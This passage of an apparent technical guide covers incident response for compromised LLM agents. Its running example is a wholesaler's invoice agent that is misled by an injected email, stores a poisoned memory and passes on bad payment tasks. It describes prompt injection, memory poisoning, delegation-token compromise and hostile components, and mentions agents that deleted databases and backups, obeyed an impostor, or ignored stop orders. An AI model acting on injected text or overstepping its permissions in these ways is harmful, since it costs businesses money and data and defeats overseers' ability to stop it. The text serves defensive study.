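
### Privacy and retention

Keeping complete logs conflicts with the data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a firm should keep no more personal data than it needs for its purpose. The wholesaler's log would hold names, phone numbers and private remarks from suppliers' emails, most of which no investigator will ever need. It would also attract thieves. But leaving out the content makes the log less useful, as Zavrak's score of 0.64 for metadata shows. Pustozerova and colleagues say that researchers have not yet studied this trade-off in depth.

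A firm can ease the conflict by separating what it stores for an investigation from what it later discloses. The wholesaler could encrypt the full context, let only two named people open it during an incident, and delete it after a set time. Routine monitoring could run automatically and show staff only the alarms.

Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log automatically and the logs to be kept for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Amendments have deferred the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An agent that processes invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the wholesaler could use six months as a guide without being legally bound by it.

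Six months of logs can be too short to trace a slow attack. Suppose a thief emails false bank details on 3 March for a supplier that sends one invoice a year, on 1 October, and the agent saves them in a note. The wholesaler pays the invoice after 30 days, and the supplier complains 20 days later, 262 days after the email. If logs are kept for six months, the record of the email disappears in early September, before the agent first uses the note. The same can happen when an attacker plants false information gradually, through many small entries that are each harmless alone.

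Keeping everything for years would solve this but reduce privacy. A more proportionate rule is to keep a record of each memory's origin for as long as the memory exists, and for some months after its deletion. This record can be short: the date, the source, the passage that led to the memory, and a link to any older memory it drew on. The wholesaler could then delete full contexts after six months and still find the email of 3 March. It would lose the rest of that day's context, including any other hostile text the agent read.

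### Tracing the entry point with ORIGIN

The entry point is where hostile content or a stolen credential first entered the agent system. Until a firm finds it, the same attack may work again. Cai and colleagues built ORIGIN, a tool from November 2026 that looks for the entry point in an application's code. They define it more narrowly, as the function call (an instruction to run a piece of the program) whose result first brought the malicious content in.

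They developed the method around an incident in GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that researches a question and writes a report. The investigation goes as follows:

1. A user complains that one report contains false information, while others were correct. The application had used web pages and the user's own document store.
2. The analyst reads the trajectory log and considers three explanations: the model made something up, someone manipulated the web pages, or someone poisoned the document store. The log is detailed enough to rule out the first two. But it describes steps such as planning an outline, and doesn't record which function calls carried them out.
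3. Analysis of the source code finds 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content. The analyst uses the log to discard calls on code paths that couldn't have led to the recorded steps, which leaves 1,518. Checking these by hand would take hours, because a function named "load" might read a web page or a stored document.
4. ORIGIN builds a graph with two layers. The lower layer shows how data can flow between the program's variables. The upper layer groups functions by their job, such as receiving input, recalling stored information, assembling a prompt or taking an action. Links between the layers connect each function to its variables.
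5. The analyst asks for all code in which recalled information flows into a prompt and from there into an action. The answer contains 135 functions, of which only eight recall stored information. The analyst picks the one that reads local files, because the user kept the documents on a local disk, and the one that writes the report as a PDF.
6. A second query asks how data could get from that file-reading call to the PDF. ORIGIN returns four possible paths, and one matches the incident. A single candidate for the entry point remains, the call that loads a document from the store.

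The result is a line of code, not the poisoned document itself. If the application logged the name of each file it loaded, the user can now find the poisoned one and remove it from a store that may hold hundreds. If it didn't, someone still has to search the documents, though the developers now know where to add that log entry.

Investigators have to trace poisoned memory in two steps, first from the agent's wrong answer or action to the stored memory, and then from the memory to its source. In an incident with Quivr, a chat assistant, an attacker's message entered the stored chat history, and the assistant recalled it in a later conversation with someone else. The analyst first traced the false answer back to the chat history. Cleaning the database at that point would not have stopped the attacker from poisoning it again. In a second trace, the analyst followed the chat history back to the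 call that receives chat messages. At the wholesaler, investigators would likewise have to trace the payment back to the note, and then the note back to the email.

Cai and colleagues applied ORIGIN to eight attack incidents in five open-source applications: GPT-Researcher, Quivr, aider, MetaGPT and SWE-agent. Each time, they narrowed the candidates to one, which was the correct entry point. The first query reduced the part of the data-flow graph that an analyst had to inspect by 64% to 94%, though the time saved could be larger or smaller. The researchers used the tool themselves, so analysts who didn't build it might do less well. Three existing code-analysis tools did much worse. Even when given the correct entry point, two of them confirmed the path in none of the eight incidents, and the third confirmed it in one.

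ORIGIN's main limit is that it covers only applications whose code fixes the order of steps. When the model chooses the next tool at run time, as in the wholesaler's accounts-payable agent, the code alone doesn't show which tool brought in the hostile text. SWE-agent does have a loop in which the model chooses tools, but ORIGIN still worked on it because the entry point and the harm were both outside that loop. ORIGIN also needs some labelling by the developers and access to the source code, which a company that rents a finished assistant doesn't have. For most production agents, investigators therefore depend on a record, made while the agent was running, of where each piece of data came from.

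### Why one rerun doesn't settle the cause

Engineers try to reproduce an ordinary software fault by running the program again with the same input. An agent may behave differently the second time because its model usually picks each token partly at random. When Dubey reran failed runs, 16% succeeded. The agent's memory, a web page it read or the vendor's version of the model may also have changed.

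Suppose the thief's email causes a wrong payment in 30% of runs. If the wholesaler repeats the task once, there is a 70% chance that the error won't recur, and staff may wrongly conclude that the email was harmless. A single rerun that does repeat the error doesn't prove the email caused it either, since the agent might have made the same mistake without the email.

Repeated runs with a control give a better answer. The wholesaler rebuilds the recorded context in a test system that can't reach the bank, then runs the task 30 times with the email and 30 times without it. The agent might request a wrong payment in nine runs with the email and in none without it. If the email made no difference, all nine wrong payments would occur in the runs with the email only about once in 1,000 such tests. Wang and colleagues used similar matched controls for ROGUE-AI, but they had to work from public reports.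 A firm with a complete log can copy the real situation much more closely.

After 15 harmless runs, the true rate of harm could still be about 20%, and after 30 it could be 11%, by the calculation that Wang and colleagues use. Either rate is far too high for an agent that handles hundreds of invoices. The test should also include the whole delegation chain, because Pustozerova and colleagues note that an incident can arise from the interaction of components that each work as expected.

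Even a clear difference only shows that the email can cause the wrong payment. To show that it did in this case, investigators need to confirm from the log that the email, or a note derived from it, was in the model's context at the time. They can then replay the recorded tool calls, without running the model again, to test whether a new rule would have stopped the payment. Sequeira and colleagues evaluated their system on recorded runs so that any change in the result had to come from the defence, not the model.

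## The first hours: stopping the agent and cutting off its authority

Finding the cause of an incident can take days, and in that time the agent may prepare more payments or copy a false account number into more notes. Responders therefore have to make sure it can no longer act. The first steps are the same for attacks and accidents, so they can begin before anyone knows which it was.

### The order of containment

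Suppose the wholesaler's clerk opens the afternoon's batch at 14:10 and finds that the cardboard supplier's account number differs from the one in the accounting system. She leaves the batch unreleased and calls the IT administrator. They then take five steps:

1. Block outgoing actions. The administrator uses a firewall or gateway outside the agents to cut the payment agent's connection to the bank and stop both agents from sending mail. He also makes their memory and shared folders read-only. This comes first because it is quick, stops most of the harm and leaves the agents' programs running with the evidence intact.
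2. Save the context and memory. They copy the context of every running task, the stored memories, the messages between the agents and the list of waiting jobs. Closing the chat or restarting the server could destroy the context.
3. Revoke credentials. The administrator cancels the agents' tokens and passwords for the mailbox, the accounting system, the contract store and the bank. The block covers only the network routes he knows about, but a cancelled credential should fail on any route. Copying comes before this step because an agent that loses its access may end the task with an error and clear its context.
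4. Freeze queued and scheduled jobs. The clerk suspends payments that the bank has accepted for a later date, since revoking the agent's token doesn't cancel them. The administrator switches off the job that starts the agent for each new mail. They delete nothing, because most of the waiting payments are genuine and the others are evidence.
5. Stop sub-agents and sessions elsewhere. The administrator ends every other session of the two agents and pauses any agent that received messages from them. This may take longest, because he may not have a complete list.

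The clerk should immediately suspend any payment due within the hour rather than leave it until the fourth step. The administrator checks that the agents have stopped by trying their old credentials on each system and looking for jobs that could still start.

The fifth step is easier if the firm has prepared for it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may start sub-agents that operators can't always see. The agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent that isn't listed.

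### Whether to stop the agent or save evidence first

Published guidance differs on the order of the first steps. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls for making forensic copies before containment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* puts revoking credentials and denying outside connections first, because these measures work even when nobody knows where the malicious content is. Dehghantanha also starts with credentials and network access, then freezes queues and takes snapshots. The government agencies tell firms to develop and test containment procedures but don't specify an order.

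Blocking the agent from outside removes most of this conflict, because it stops the harm without touching the evidence. Responders only have to choose between stopping the harm and saving the evidence when they can't block the agent without ending its program. For example, a coding agent may be deleting files on the computer it runs on. If it deletes 20 files a minute and copying its context takes ten minutes, it will delete another 200 files while responders save the evidence. That may be acceptable if last night's backup holds them all. If the files can't be recovered, the firm should end the program and accept the loss of evidence.

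Delay can also increase the harm. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent may follow one wrong decision with further actions based on it. But only limits set beforehand can prevent harm that happens too fast for anyone to stop, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds.

Stolen credentials are another exception, because a thief can use them without going through the agent, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts. In such a case the firm should revoke the credentials first.

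CoSAI's advice on memory is inconsistent. For models with memory, its framework lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history as containment, but both would destroy the evidence of a planted note unless someone had copied it first. In its safer sample playbook for memory attacks, responders suspend access to the suspicious part of the memory, give analysts a snapshot, and delete or relabel entries only after the analysis.

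### Why closing the chat is not enough

Closing the chat ends one program, but other systems may still accept the tokens that program used. Many tokens carry a signature that the receiving system can check without contacting the issuer. This saves time, but the system may still accept a token after the issuer has cancelled it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation of such tokens "extremely hard or even impossible". One remedy it proposes is to have tokens expire after about five minutes, although having to request new ones slows the agent down slightly.

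*AgentCap* (2026) describes a gateway that checks before every action whether the agent's token has been revoked. A revoked token fails at the next call, provided every call goes through the gateway. Systems that check permissions only at startup are riskier because they can keep relying on outdated approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit these approvals, so responders may have to restart such systems or clear their stored approvals.

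The harm from a slow revocation depends on the agent's speed. If an agent makes *r* calls a second and revocation takes *w* seconds to reach every system, the number of calls that can still get through is up to

*r* × *w*.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) argues that engineers chose today's delays for human users. A one-minute delay allows 60 unauthorised operations at one request a second, but an agent making 20 requests a second could complete 1,200. The wholesaler's agent is much slower. If it requests one payment every two minutes, it can make two or three requests during a five-minute delay, and these still have to wait for the clerk.

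Delegated tasks can also continue after an agent is stopped. If the administrator stops only the accounts-payable agent, the payment agent still has its last message and may add the payment to the next batch. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore calls for reliably tracking every process an agent has started or delegated, and for a safe way to resume work if the stop proves unnecessary.

Sub-agents may hold tokens of their own. In AgentCap's design, a token that an agent passes on can't expire later than the token it came from. If the original expires at time *e* and the derived one at *e*′, then

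*e*′ ≤ *e*.

Responders then know when the last derived token will expire, even if they can't find every token. Revoking the tokens sooner is harder. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* reports that the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, has called this problem "largely unsolved" for chains in which agents narrow tokens without contacting the issuer.

Finally, other agents may have read the same content. If a customer-service agent shares the wholesaler's mailbox, it may have stored the thief's account number too, and could pass it back to the accounts-payable agent after that agent restarts with a clean memory. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises firms to block the malicious document, address or email so that the system can't retrieve it again. The block should cover every agent that can reach the content.

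### Stopping only part of the agent

A full stop interrupts legitimate work, so firms also need milder options. Dehghantanha suggests pausing an agent's ability to act, having it simulate its actions, or requiring human approval, while keeping the session for investigators. The Isle of Man centre recommends read-only tools and approvals when an agent misuses its tools. At the wholesaler, the main options would have these effects:

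| Option | What continues | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The agent reads invoices and checks them against orders and contracts. | The clerk has to prepare payments and answer suppliers, and the agent stores no new notes. |
| Removing one tool, here the link to the payment agent | The agent checks invoices, answers suppliers and stores notes. | The clerk has to prepare supplier payments. |
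| Human approval for each action | All work continues, but slowly. | Every payment request, reply and new note waits for the clerk. |
| Full stop of both agents | Staff can still use the mailbox, accounting system and bank portal. | Staff do all invoice work by hand, and the finance director can't use the payment agent for customer refunds. |

Read-only mode is safe only if data can't leave through the agent's answers, as it did in EchoLeak. Removing one tool works when responders know which tool is involved and the agent has no other way to cause the same harm. If the thief's email has also changed the agent's memory, the agent can still send suppliers false information after responders remove its link to the payment agent.

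Human approval suits an agent that takes few actions a day. It would be the hardest option for the wholesaler to sustain, because the clerk might have to decide on hundreds of requests. A two-day full stop would delay few payments if staff dealt with urgent invoices by hand, because the cardboard supplier allows thirty days for payment. A firm whose agent answers customers around the clock would have more reason to keep part of it running.

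Any stop can leave a task half finished. For example, the ledger may show an invoice as paid although the payment never reached the batch. Dehghantanha advises that a stop should not require the agent to complete a risky action first, and that staff should be able to repeat the cleanup without causing further changes. The wholesaler could make the cleanup repeatable by giving each payment a unique number, so that running it twice can't create a second payment.

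### A triage rule

The choice between these options depends on what the agent's permissions allow, whether the firm can undo the result, and whether the agent is still acting. The Isle of Man centre asks similar questions when it judges severity, including whether the incident is ongoing and whether the agent has broad permissions. A simple rule combines them:

| Can the agent do harm that the firm can't undo? | Is it still acting? | Response |
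|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, or unknown | Full stop at once. End the program if no outside block is available. |
| Yes | No | Take the five steps in order, with time for complete copies. |
| No | Yes, or unknown | Switch to read-only mode and save the evidence. |
| No | No | Remove the tool involved or require approval while staff investigate. |

The first column has to include actions the agent can trigger through others, such as having the payment agent prepare a payment. An agent also counts as still acting if it has jobs waiting or if someone else may hold its credentials.

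A company may therefore need to stop an agent immediately even when an incident appears to be over. When the supplier complains on 2 June about a payment released on 14 May, the false note is still in the agent's memory, and paying the next invoice could send more money to the thief.

Staff should know before an emergency which of an agent's actions they can undo. The government agencies recommend classifying the actions beforehand by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The wholesaler could mark a draft as easy to reverse, a ledger change as reversible from the backup, and a released payment or sent email as irreversible.

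### Who may order a stop

In CoSAI's sample division of roles, the incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries it out, legal staff advise, and the communications team is kept informed. This suits a large company but may be too slow for the first minutes, since the wholesaler's lawyer may be in a meeting while the bank processes a payment.

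The wholesaler would do better to let the clerk or the administrator on duty order a temporary stop without asking anyone, and to require the incident commander's approval for a restart. A mistaken stop creates a few hours of manual work, but the company may lose the whole payment if staff wait for permission. The incident commander should also decide on steps that are harder to reverse, such as deleting the agent's memory.

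Staff should stop the agent through a control outside it that checks their identity. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeys any request to stop gives attackers another way to cause harm, and a manipulated agent may ignore a genuine order. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore requires software outside the model to make every decision about access.

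Software can also trigger a stop. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. But false alarms make automatic full stops disruptive. A detector that produces 45 alarms a month, as in the earlier calculation, would stop the agent for 45 hours a month if each alarm took an hour to clear. The wholesaler could instead have the software hold only the suspicious payment and let the clerk decide whether to stop the agent completely.

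### What only the provider can do

CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's basic robustness, the servers that run it and standard safeguards. Companies that use the model handle their own prompts, filters, compliance checks and incident detection. This general division doesn't settle who has to do what during an incident. In practice, the tasks divide roughly as follows:

| Task | The firm | The model or software provider |
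|---|---|---|
| Cut off access | Disconnects the agent from its mail, files and bank | Ends sessions on its servers and cancels tokens it holds for customers |
| Save evidence | Copies its own logs, mail and any memory it can export | Preserves context and network records on its servers |
| Limit the agent | Removes tools and permissions | Withdraws a faulty feature or model version for all customers |
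| Repair the flaw | Changes its own settings and connectors | Repairs the hosted product |

The firm should start with the items in its own column and contact the provider at the same time. A firm that rents a finished assistant may be unable to copy the context, which the provider may delete on a fixed schedule. After an attack like ShadowLeak, the provider may also hold the only network records.

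CoSAI advises firms to define incident duties in their contracts with cloud, model and software providers. The wholesaler's contracts would name an emergency contact, set a deadline for cancelling tokens and require providers to preserve records on request. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" that would invalidate a revoked credential and every credential derived from it, without relying on the agent's cooperation. The switch would still take effect only once the revocation reached the other companies' systems.

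### How long containment takes

Dehghantanha defines time-to-contain as

TTC = *t*<sub>contain</sub> − *t*<sub>start</sub>,

the time from the start of an incident until someone or something stops it. He recommends reporting the median and the slowest results from repeated drills, but gives no measured values. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) cites a paper by Sajjad Khan, *Stop Means Stop* (2026), on measuring and repairing gaps in how agent frameworks enforce their stop controls.

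The Drift attackers began exporting data on 8 August 2025, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, so the time-to-contain was 12 days. In incidents like this, most of that time may pass before anyone notices the theft, so a firm should also record the time from detection to containment.

Early warnings may come only seconds before a violation. *The Law of Stop* cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. If an agent takes ten seconds per step, that leaves 30 to 40 seconds, which is enough time for software to pause the agent but probably not for an administrator who has to be reached by phone.

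A firm can run a drill to measure how long it takes to stop an agent. Dehghantanha suggests starting a harmless but detectable fault, such as an endless loop, and timing the stop. The wholesaler should time each system separately, because the agent can act until the last one rejects its credentials. If cutting off access takes two minutes for the mailbox, five for the accounting system and 45 for the bank, where only the finance director can change access, the agent can still act for 45 minutes. Letting a second person change access at the bank would shorten that time more than any improvement to the other two systems.

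## Separate playbooks for each kind of failure

Once the wholesaler's agents can no longer act, the repairs its staff need to make depend on the kind of failure. Deleting a hostile email doesn't remove any false notes an agent has already made from it, and restoring a database doesn't cancel a stolen token.

### CoSAI's six sample playbooks

CoSAI's framework includes six sample playbooks written in the style of CACAO, a standard format for playbooks whose steps software or people can carry out.

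| Playbook | What starts it | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | unusual patterns in a training dataset | A person compares them with known signs of poisoning. |
| Prompt injection | known attack text in a user's message, a retrieved document or an agent's settings | Depending on where the text was, suspend the user's session, filter the document or switch off the agent. Then alert the security team. |
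| Memory injection (MINJA) | a suspicious new memory | Suspend access to that part of the memory, analyse it, delete or relabel entries, and reset the agent if necessary. |
| Poisoned search tags | suspicious tags on a stored item | Remove the item from the search index, correct its tags by hand and rebuild the index. |
| Stolen cloud credentials | unusual activity in a cloud account | Isolate the server, revoke its keys, reduce permissions, find out what data left, and notify regulators and customers. |
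| AgentPoison | unusual retrieval patterns or trigger phrases | Isolate the records, review them by hand, purge them and update the index. |

A firm that rents its model has little use for the playbook on training data. The playbook on cloud credentials matches CoSAI's case study of the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One. That breach involved no AI system, and the attacker took data on more than 106 million people.

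The injection playbook has a serious gap. It suspends the session only if the hostile text came from a user. If the text came from a retrieved document, responders filter the document and leave the session running. This works if the filter finds the text before the model processes it. Otherwise the agent may already have acted, and the playbook has no step for finding out what it did. Both memory playbooks have a similar gap, because they remove false records without reviewing the decisions the agent based on them.

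Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI advises firms to try to reproduce an attack before they return a system to production, but none of the six samples includes such a test. Five of them contain a "decision" step, which is missing from the framework's list of CACAO step types. Software that follows the standard strictly might therefore reject those five, and firms should treat the samples as outlines.

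CoSAI has no playbook for a delegation-chain compromise, a hostile component or harm without an attacker, although its list of incident types includes unexpected actions by agents and attacks on software dependencies. Its advice on agents is to disable tools, strengthen authorisation and check for excessive privileges, but none of this helps responders find the tokens and tasks that a compromised agent has already passed on.

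### Five playbooks compared

The table below outlines a playbook for each of the five failures. The scoping question determines how far responders have to search for damage. The steps for injection and memory poisoning build on CoSAI's samples. We inferred the steps for the other three from how those failures work, and they are untested.

| Failure | Trigger | Scoping question | Eradication | Recovery | Test before restart | Usual mistake |
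|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An agent reads outside text and then does something nobody asked for. | Which agents read the text, and what could each of them do? | Remove the text everywhere and block the action it led to. | Reverse the actions and give tools back one at a time. | Replay the text and reworded versions of it. | Deleting one email and restarting |
| Memory poisoning | An agent relies on a fact that conflicts with an official record. | When did the agent store the first false entry, and what has it decided since? | Delete the entry, its copies and its source. | Restore an earlier memory and correct later decisions. | Repeat tasks that recalled the entry. | Deleting only the entry that staff noticed |
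| Delegation-chain compromise | An agent uses authority that the original request didn't call for. | Which tokens and tasks did the compromised link pass on? | Revoke the tokens, cancel the tasks and repair the permission check. | Issue narrower tokens, one link at a time. | Send a forbidden request through the whole chain. | Revoking only the last agent's token |
| Hostile component | A security notice appears, or a component's code or description changes. | Which machines ran it, which secrets could it read, and which tasks had its description in context? | Remove it or pin a clean version, rebuild the machines and replace the secrets. | Reconnect services with the new secrets and correct affected work. | Run the replacement with fake secrets and watch its connections. | Updating the package but keeping the old secrets |
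| Harm without an attacker | Data disappears, leaks or changes, or money goes astray, with no sign of an attack. | Which other agents face the same hazard or hold the same permission? | Remove the hazard or the permission. | Restore the data and redo work lost since the backup. | Repeat the task in a copy and try the harmful action directly. | Adding a warning to the agent's instructions |

### Prompt injection

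Responders should search every agent's logs for the hostile text, not only the logs of the agent that misbehaved. A customer-service agent that shares the mailbox, for example, may have stored the thief's details with no visible effect. They should search for the email's identifier first and then for distinctive phrases from its text, because the thief may have sent several versions.

The damage may go beyond the actions recorded in the log. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a guest article by Deloitte consultants for the Cloud Security Alliance, recommends asking what an attacker could have reached from the compromised session, including the documents the agent could retrieve, the tools it could call and the other systems that trusted its output. If the log is incomplete and the firm can't rule out a leak, it should treat everything within reach as possibly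 exposed.

Removing the email doesn't stop the thief from sending another, and a filter for its exact wording is easy to get around. The firm also has to block the action the text led to. For the wholesaler, that means allowing payments only to account numbers from the accounting system.

The right test depends on the repair. If staff changed the model or its instructions, they have to test it many times with the email and reworded versions, because a few clean runs prove little. If they added a rule in ordinary software, they can send it a forbidden payment request directly. The rule should block every such request, so a single payment that gets through shows that the repair has failed.

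Meghnagi and colleagues also recommend rerunning a standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks after every repair, because a change to an agent's instructions or guardrails can affect unrelated behaviour. The wholesaler's ordinary tasks should include a genuine change of bank details. Otherwise staff may discover only after the restart that the clerk cannot approve one under the new rule.

### Memory poisoning

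A backup is safe only if it was made before the first false entry. In the earlier wholesaler case, the agent stored the thief's account number on 3 March and used it for an invoice on 14 April. If staff assume the trouble began with the invoice and restore the agent's memory from the 13 April backup, they will also restore the thief's account number.

Restoring the agent's memory to its 2 March state removes the note and every copy, but also everything else the agent has learned since. If the agent writes 20 notes each working day and staff discover the problem on 2 June, they lose about 1,300 notes, nearly all of them genuine. They can set these notes aside and restore them after checking them against official records. If the firm has recorded where each note came from, staff can instead delete only the false note and the notes derived from it.

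A deleted document may also remain in the search index. CoSAI tells responders to rebuild the index after they correct poisoned search tags, and the same step makes sense for any agent that retrieves documents by similarity.

Cleaning the memory doesn't correct what the agent has already done. Responders should list every decision in which the agent recalled the false note or a copy, and check each one against a source outside the agent. If the logs don't include memory reads, the list has to include every decision the note could have affected. The wholesaler would then have to check all supplier payments since 3 March.

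Before the restart, staff should repeat the tasks that recalled the false note and check that neither the note nor a copy enters the context. They should also give the original email to a test version of the agent. If it stores the claim again, the next such email will undo the cleanup.

### Delegation-chain compromise

Responders can map the damage by following tasks and tokens forward from the compromised agent. Let *A*₀ contain only that agent. At each round, they add the agents that received something from it or from another affected agent:

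*A*ₖ₊₁ = *A*ₖ ∪ {agents that received a task or token from an agent in *A*ₖ after that agent was affected}.

They stop when a round adds no new agents. The time condition keeps the list from including every agent in the company. Suppose an attacker takes over the accounts-payable agent at 09:00, and it sends the payment agent a task at 09:30. A report that the payment agent sent to a third agent at 09:10 can't have passed on the compromise, but one sent at 10:00 could have.

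For each agent on the list, staff write down the tokens it obtained, including refresh tokens, and the tasks it started, including any scheduled for later, such as a payment due next month. If the server that issues tokens kept no record of the agent's tokens, the bank and the other receiving systems may be able to list their active sessions.

Staff are likely to notice the last agent in the chain first, because the harm appears there. At the wholesaler, this is the payment agent. If staff replace only its token, the accounts-payable agent could still send the same request again. Revoking only the first agent's token can also fail, because tokens that other agents obtained with it may remain valid.

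Issuing new tokens doesn't repair a missing check. In AppOmni's ticket attack, new tokens would have carried the same administrator's permissions. Once the wholesaler has repaired the check, it can reconnect the payment agent first and test it with forbidden requests while no other agent can reach it. Staff can then reconnect the accounts-payable agent and have it request a payment to a new account. That request should fail, and so should any attempt to use an old token.

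### Hostile components

Staff should revoke the old passwords and other secrets at once but create new ones only on a clean machine, because a malicious package still running on the infected machine can collect the new ones too. Uninstalling the package may leave backdoors behind, so the safest response is to rebuild the machine from a trusted copy.

The list of secrets to replace should include every secret the component could read, even if the logs don't show that it read them. An old secret can stay dangerous for months, as the unrevoked key in the second LiteLLM attack did.

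Whether to remove a component or pin an earlier version depends on who made it harmful. LiteLLM's developers were victims, so their customers could reasonably return to a version from before the attack. The publisher of postmark-mcp was the attacker, so removing the connector was safer than returning to a clean version.

Before reconnecting a replacement, staff can run it in an isolated system with fake passwords and watch which addresses it contacts. For a mail connector, they can send a test message and check that it goes only to the intended recipient. A malicious component may stay inactive for several days, so staff should keep monitoring the replacement's connections after the restart.

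### Harm without an attacker

It is hard to prove that nobody attacked. If staff have found no hostile text, stolen credential or altered component, some of them can start this playbook while others keep looking for signs of an attack. This gets the business its data back sooner and doesn't harm the investigation, as long as staff have saved the evidence.

Removing either the shared database or the agent's permission to change it would probably have prevented the Replit deletion. After making a fix like this, a firm should check its other agents for the same combination, since one of them may cause the next accident.

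The ROGUE-AI experiments suggest that repeating a rule or changing models is a weak fix. After removing the hazard or the permission, staff should use the agent's credentials to try the harmful action directly in a copy of the system and confirm that it fails.

A restored backup lacks any changes made after it was taken. If the wholesaler's agent deletes supplier records at 15:00 and the last backup is from 02:00, staff have to re-enter 13 hours of changes from emails and bank records. They also have to check what other agents did while the records were missing.

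Accidents need a proper review too. CoSAI recommends holding one within two weeks and looking for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. Its list of possible causes includes new attack techniques, but also design flaws, faulty controls and operational failures, which don't require an attacker.

### One incident that needs three playbooks

The five failures can occur together. The following timeline extends the wholesaler's case, in which a thief's email creates a false memory and the payment agent acts on it.

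| Time | Event | Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | An email in the cardboard supplier's name leads the accounts-payable agent to store a false account number. | – |
| 14 April | The agent uses the number for an €8,400 invoice and writes a second note about it. | – |
| 14 May | The clerk releases the payment. | – |
| 20 May | The supplier sends an invoice for €3,100. The payment agent prepares it for 19 June with the same false number. | – |
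| 2 June, 09:20 | The supplier asks for its money. The clerk compares account numbers, orders a stop and calls the bank. | Containment |
| 10:15 | Both agents have stopped. The log for 14 April shows that the number came from a note. | Memory poisoning |
| 11:00 | The note's origin record leads to the email of 3 March. Staff search all agents' logs for it. | Prompt injection |
| 11:40 | The customer-service agent read the email too and stored the number. Staff stop that agent and find two similar emails in other suppliers' names. | Prompt injection and memory poisoning |
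| 13:30 | A program compares all 640 payment requests since 3 March with the accounting system. Two have the false number. The clerk cancels the €3,100 payment. | Delegation-chain compromise |
| 3 June | Staff delete the notes and their copies, block the emails and limit the payment agent to account numbers from the accounting system. They also replace its token with a narrower one. | All three |
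| 4 June | Staff run the tests from all three playbooks in a system that can't reach the bank. | All three |
| 5 June | The agents restart in read-only mode. | Recovery |
| 9 June | The agents prepare payments again, and the clerk checks every account number for the first month. | Recovery |

The staff traced the payment back to the note and the note back to the email, then looked for everything else the email had affected. If they had used only the memory playbook for the accounts-payable agent, the customer-service agent would have kept its copy of the false number. Cleaning the accounts-payable agent's memory also would not have changed the €3,100 payment, which was already with the payment agent.

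Each playbook therefore needs a rule for when to open another. If a false note came from outside text, staff open the injection playbook. If an agent with a memory read hostile text, they open the memory poisoning playbook. If an affected agent passed on work, they open the delegation playbook. CACAO has a step type that starts another playbook, but none of CoSAI's samples uses it. CoSAI's injection sample ends when staff log the incident, and it doesn't include checking the agent's memory.

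An agent should restart only when it has passed the tests in every open playbook. One person has to track this, because several teams may each believe their part is finished. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four owners of an AI incident: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. At the wholesaler, the incident commander would do the tracking.

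The combined incident also needs a single severity rating. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a method from OWASP that rates five kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and uses the highest as the overall rating. If the wholesaler rates the damage to its data at 3 and everything else at 2, the incident is rated 3. An average would give 2.2 and make the poisoned records look less urgent.

### Evidence that playbooks help

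Experts favour AI incident playbooks, but their opinion is weak evidence that playbooks work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, rank incident response frameworks and playbooks third among AI security projects for cost-effectiveness. They calculated each project's score as

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1)).

Fourteen workshop participants rated importance, seven other experts rated effort, and the researchers counted existing projects. Playbooks scored 1.00, compared with 2.29 for the top item, a shared library of security resources. Auditing protocols have a score of 1.74 in an appendix, and including them would put playbooks fourth.

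Playbooks did not make the top ten for importance. They averaged 11.5 on a scale that converts the experts' five grades to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If all 14 experts rated playbooks, a single top grade would contribute about seven of the 11.5 points, so one person's opinion could change the ranking. The score also reflects how valuable developing playbooks would be for the whole field, which may differ from their value to one company.

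Exercises could provide better evidence. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, and Gekker and colleagues want exercises and empirical studies to validate playbooks before firms adopt them widely. Neither reports how teams performed with and without a playbook. A firm could run a first test by giving two teams the same simulated incident, one team with the playbook and the other with only the general response plan, and counting the affected agents and payments each team misses.

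Tests of AI agents as responders provide indirect evidence. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten compromised cloud servers, together with security alerts and scan results. The models had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan. Only 30% to 40% of the attackers' actions were of a kind that triggers alerts, and the rest left traces that the models had to find on the disk. Three models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints. These are some of the results:

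| Model | Problems detected | Repairs planned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

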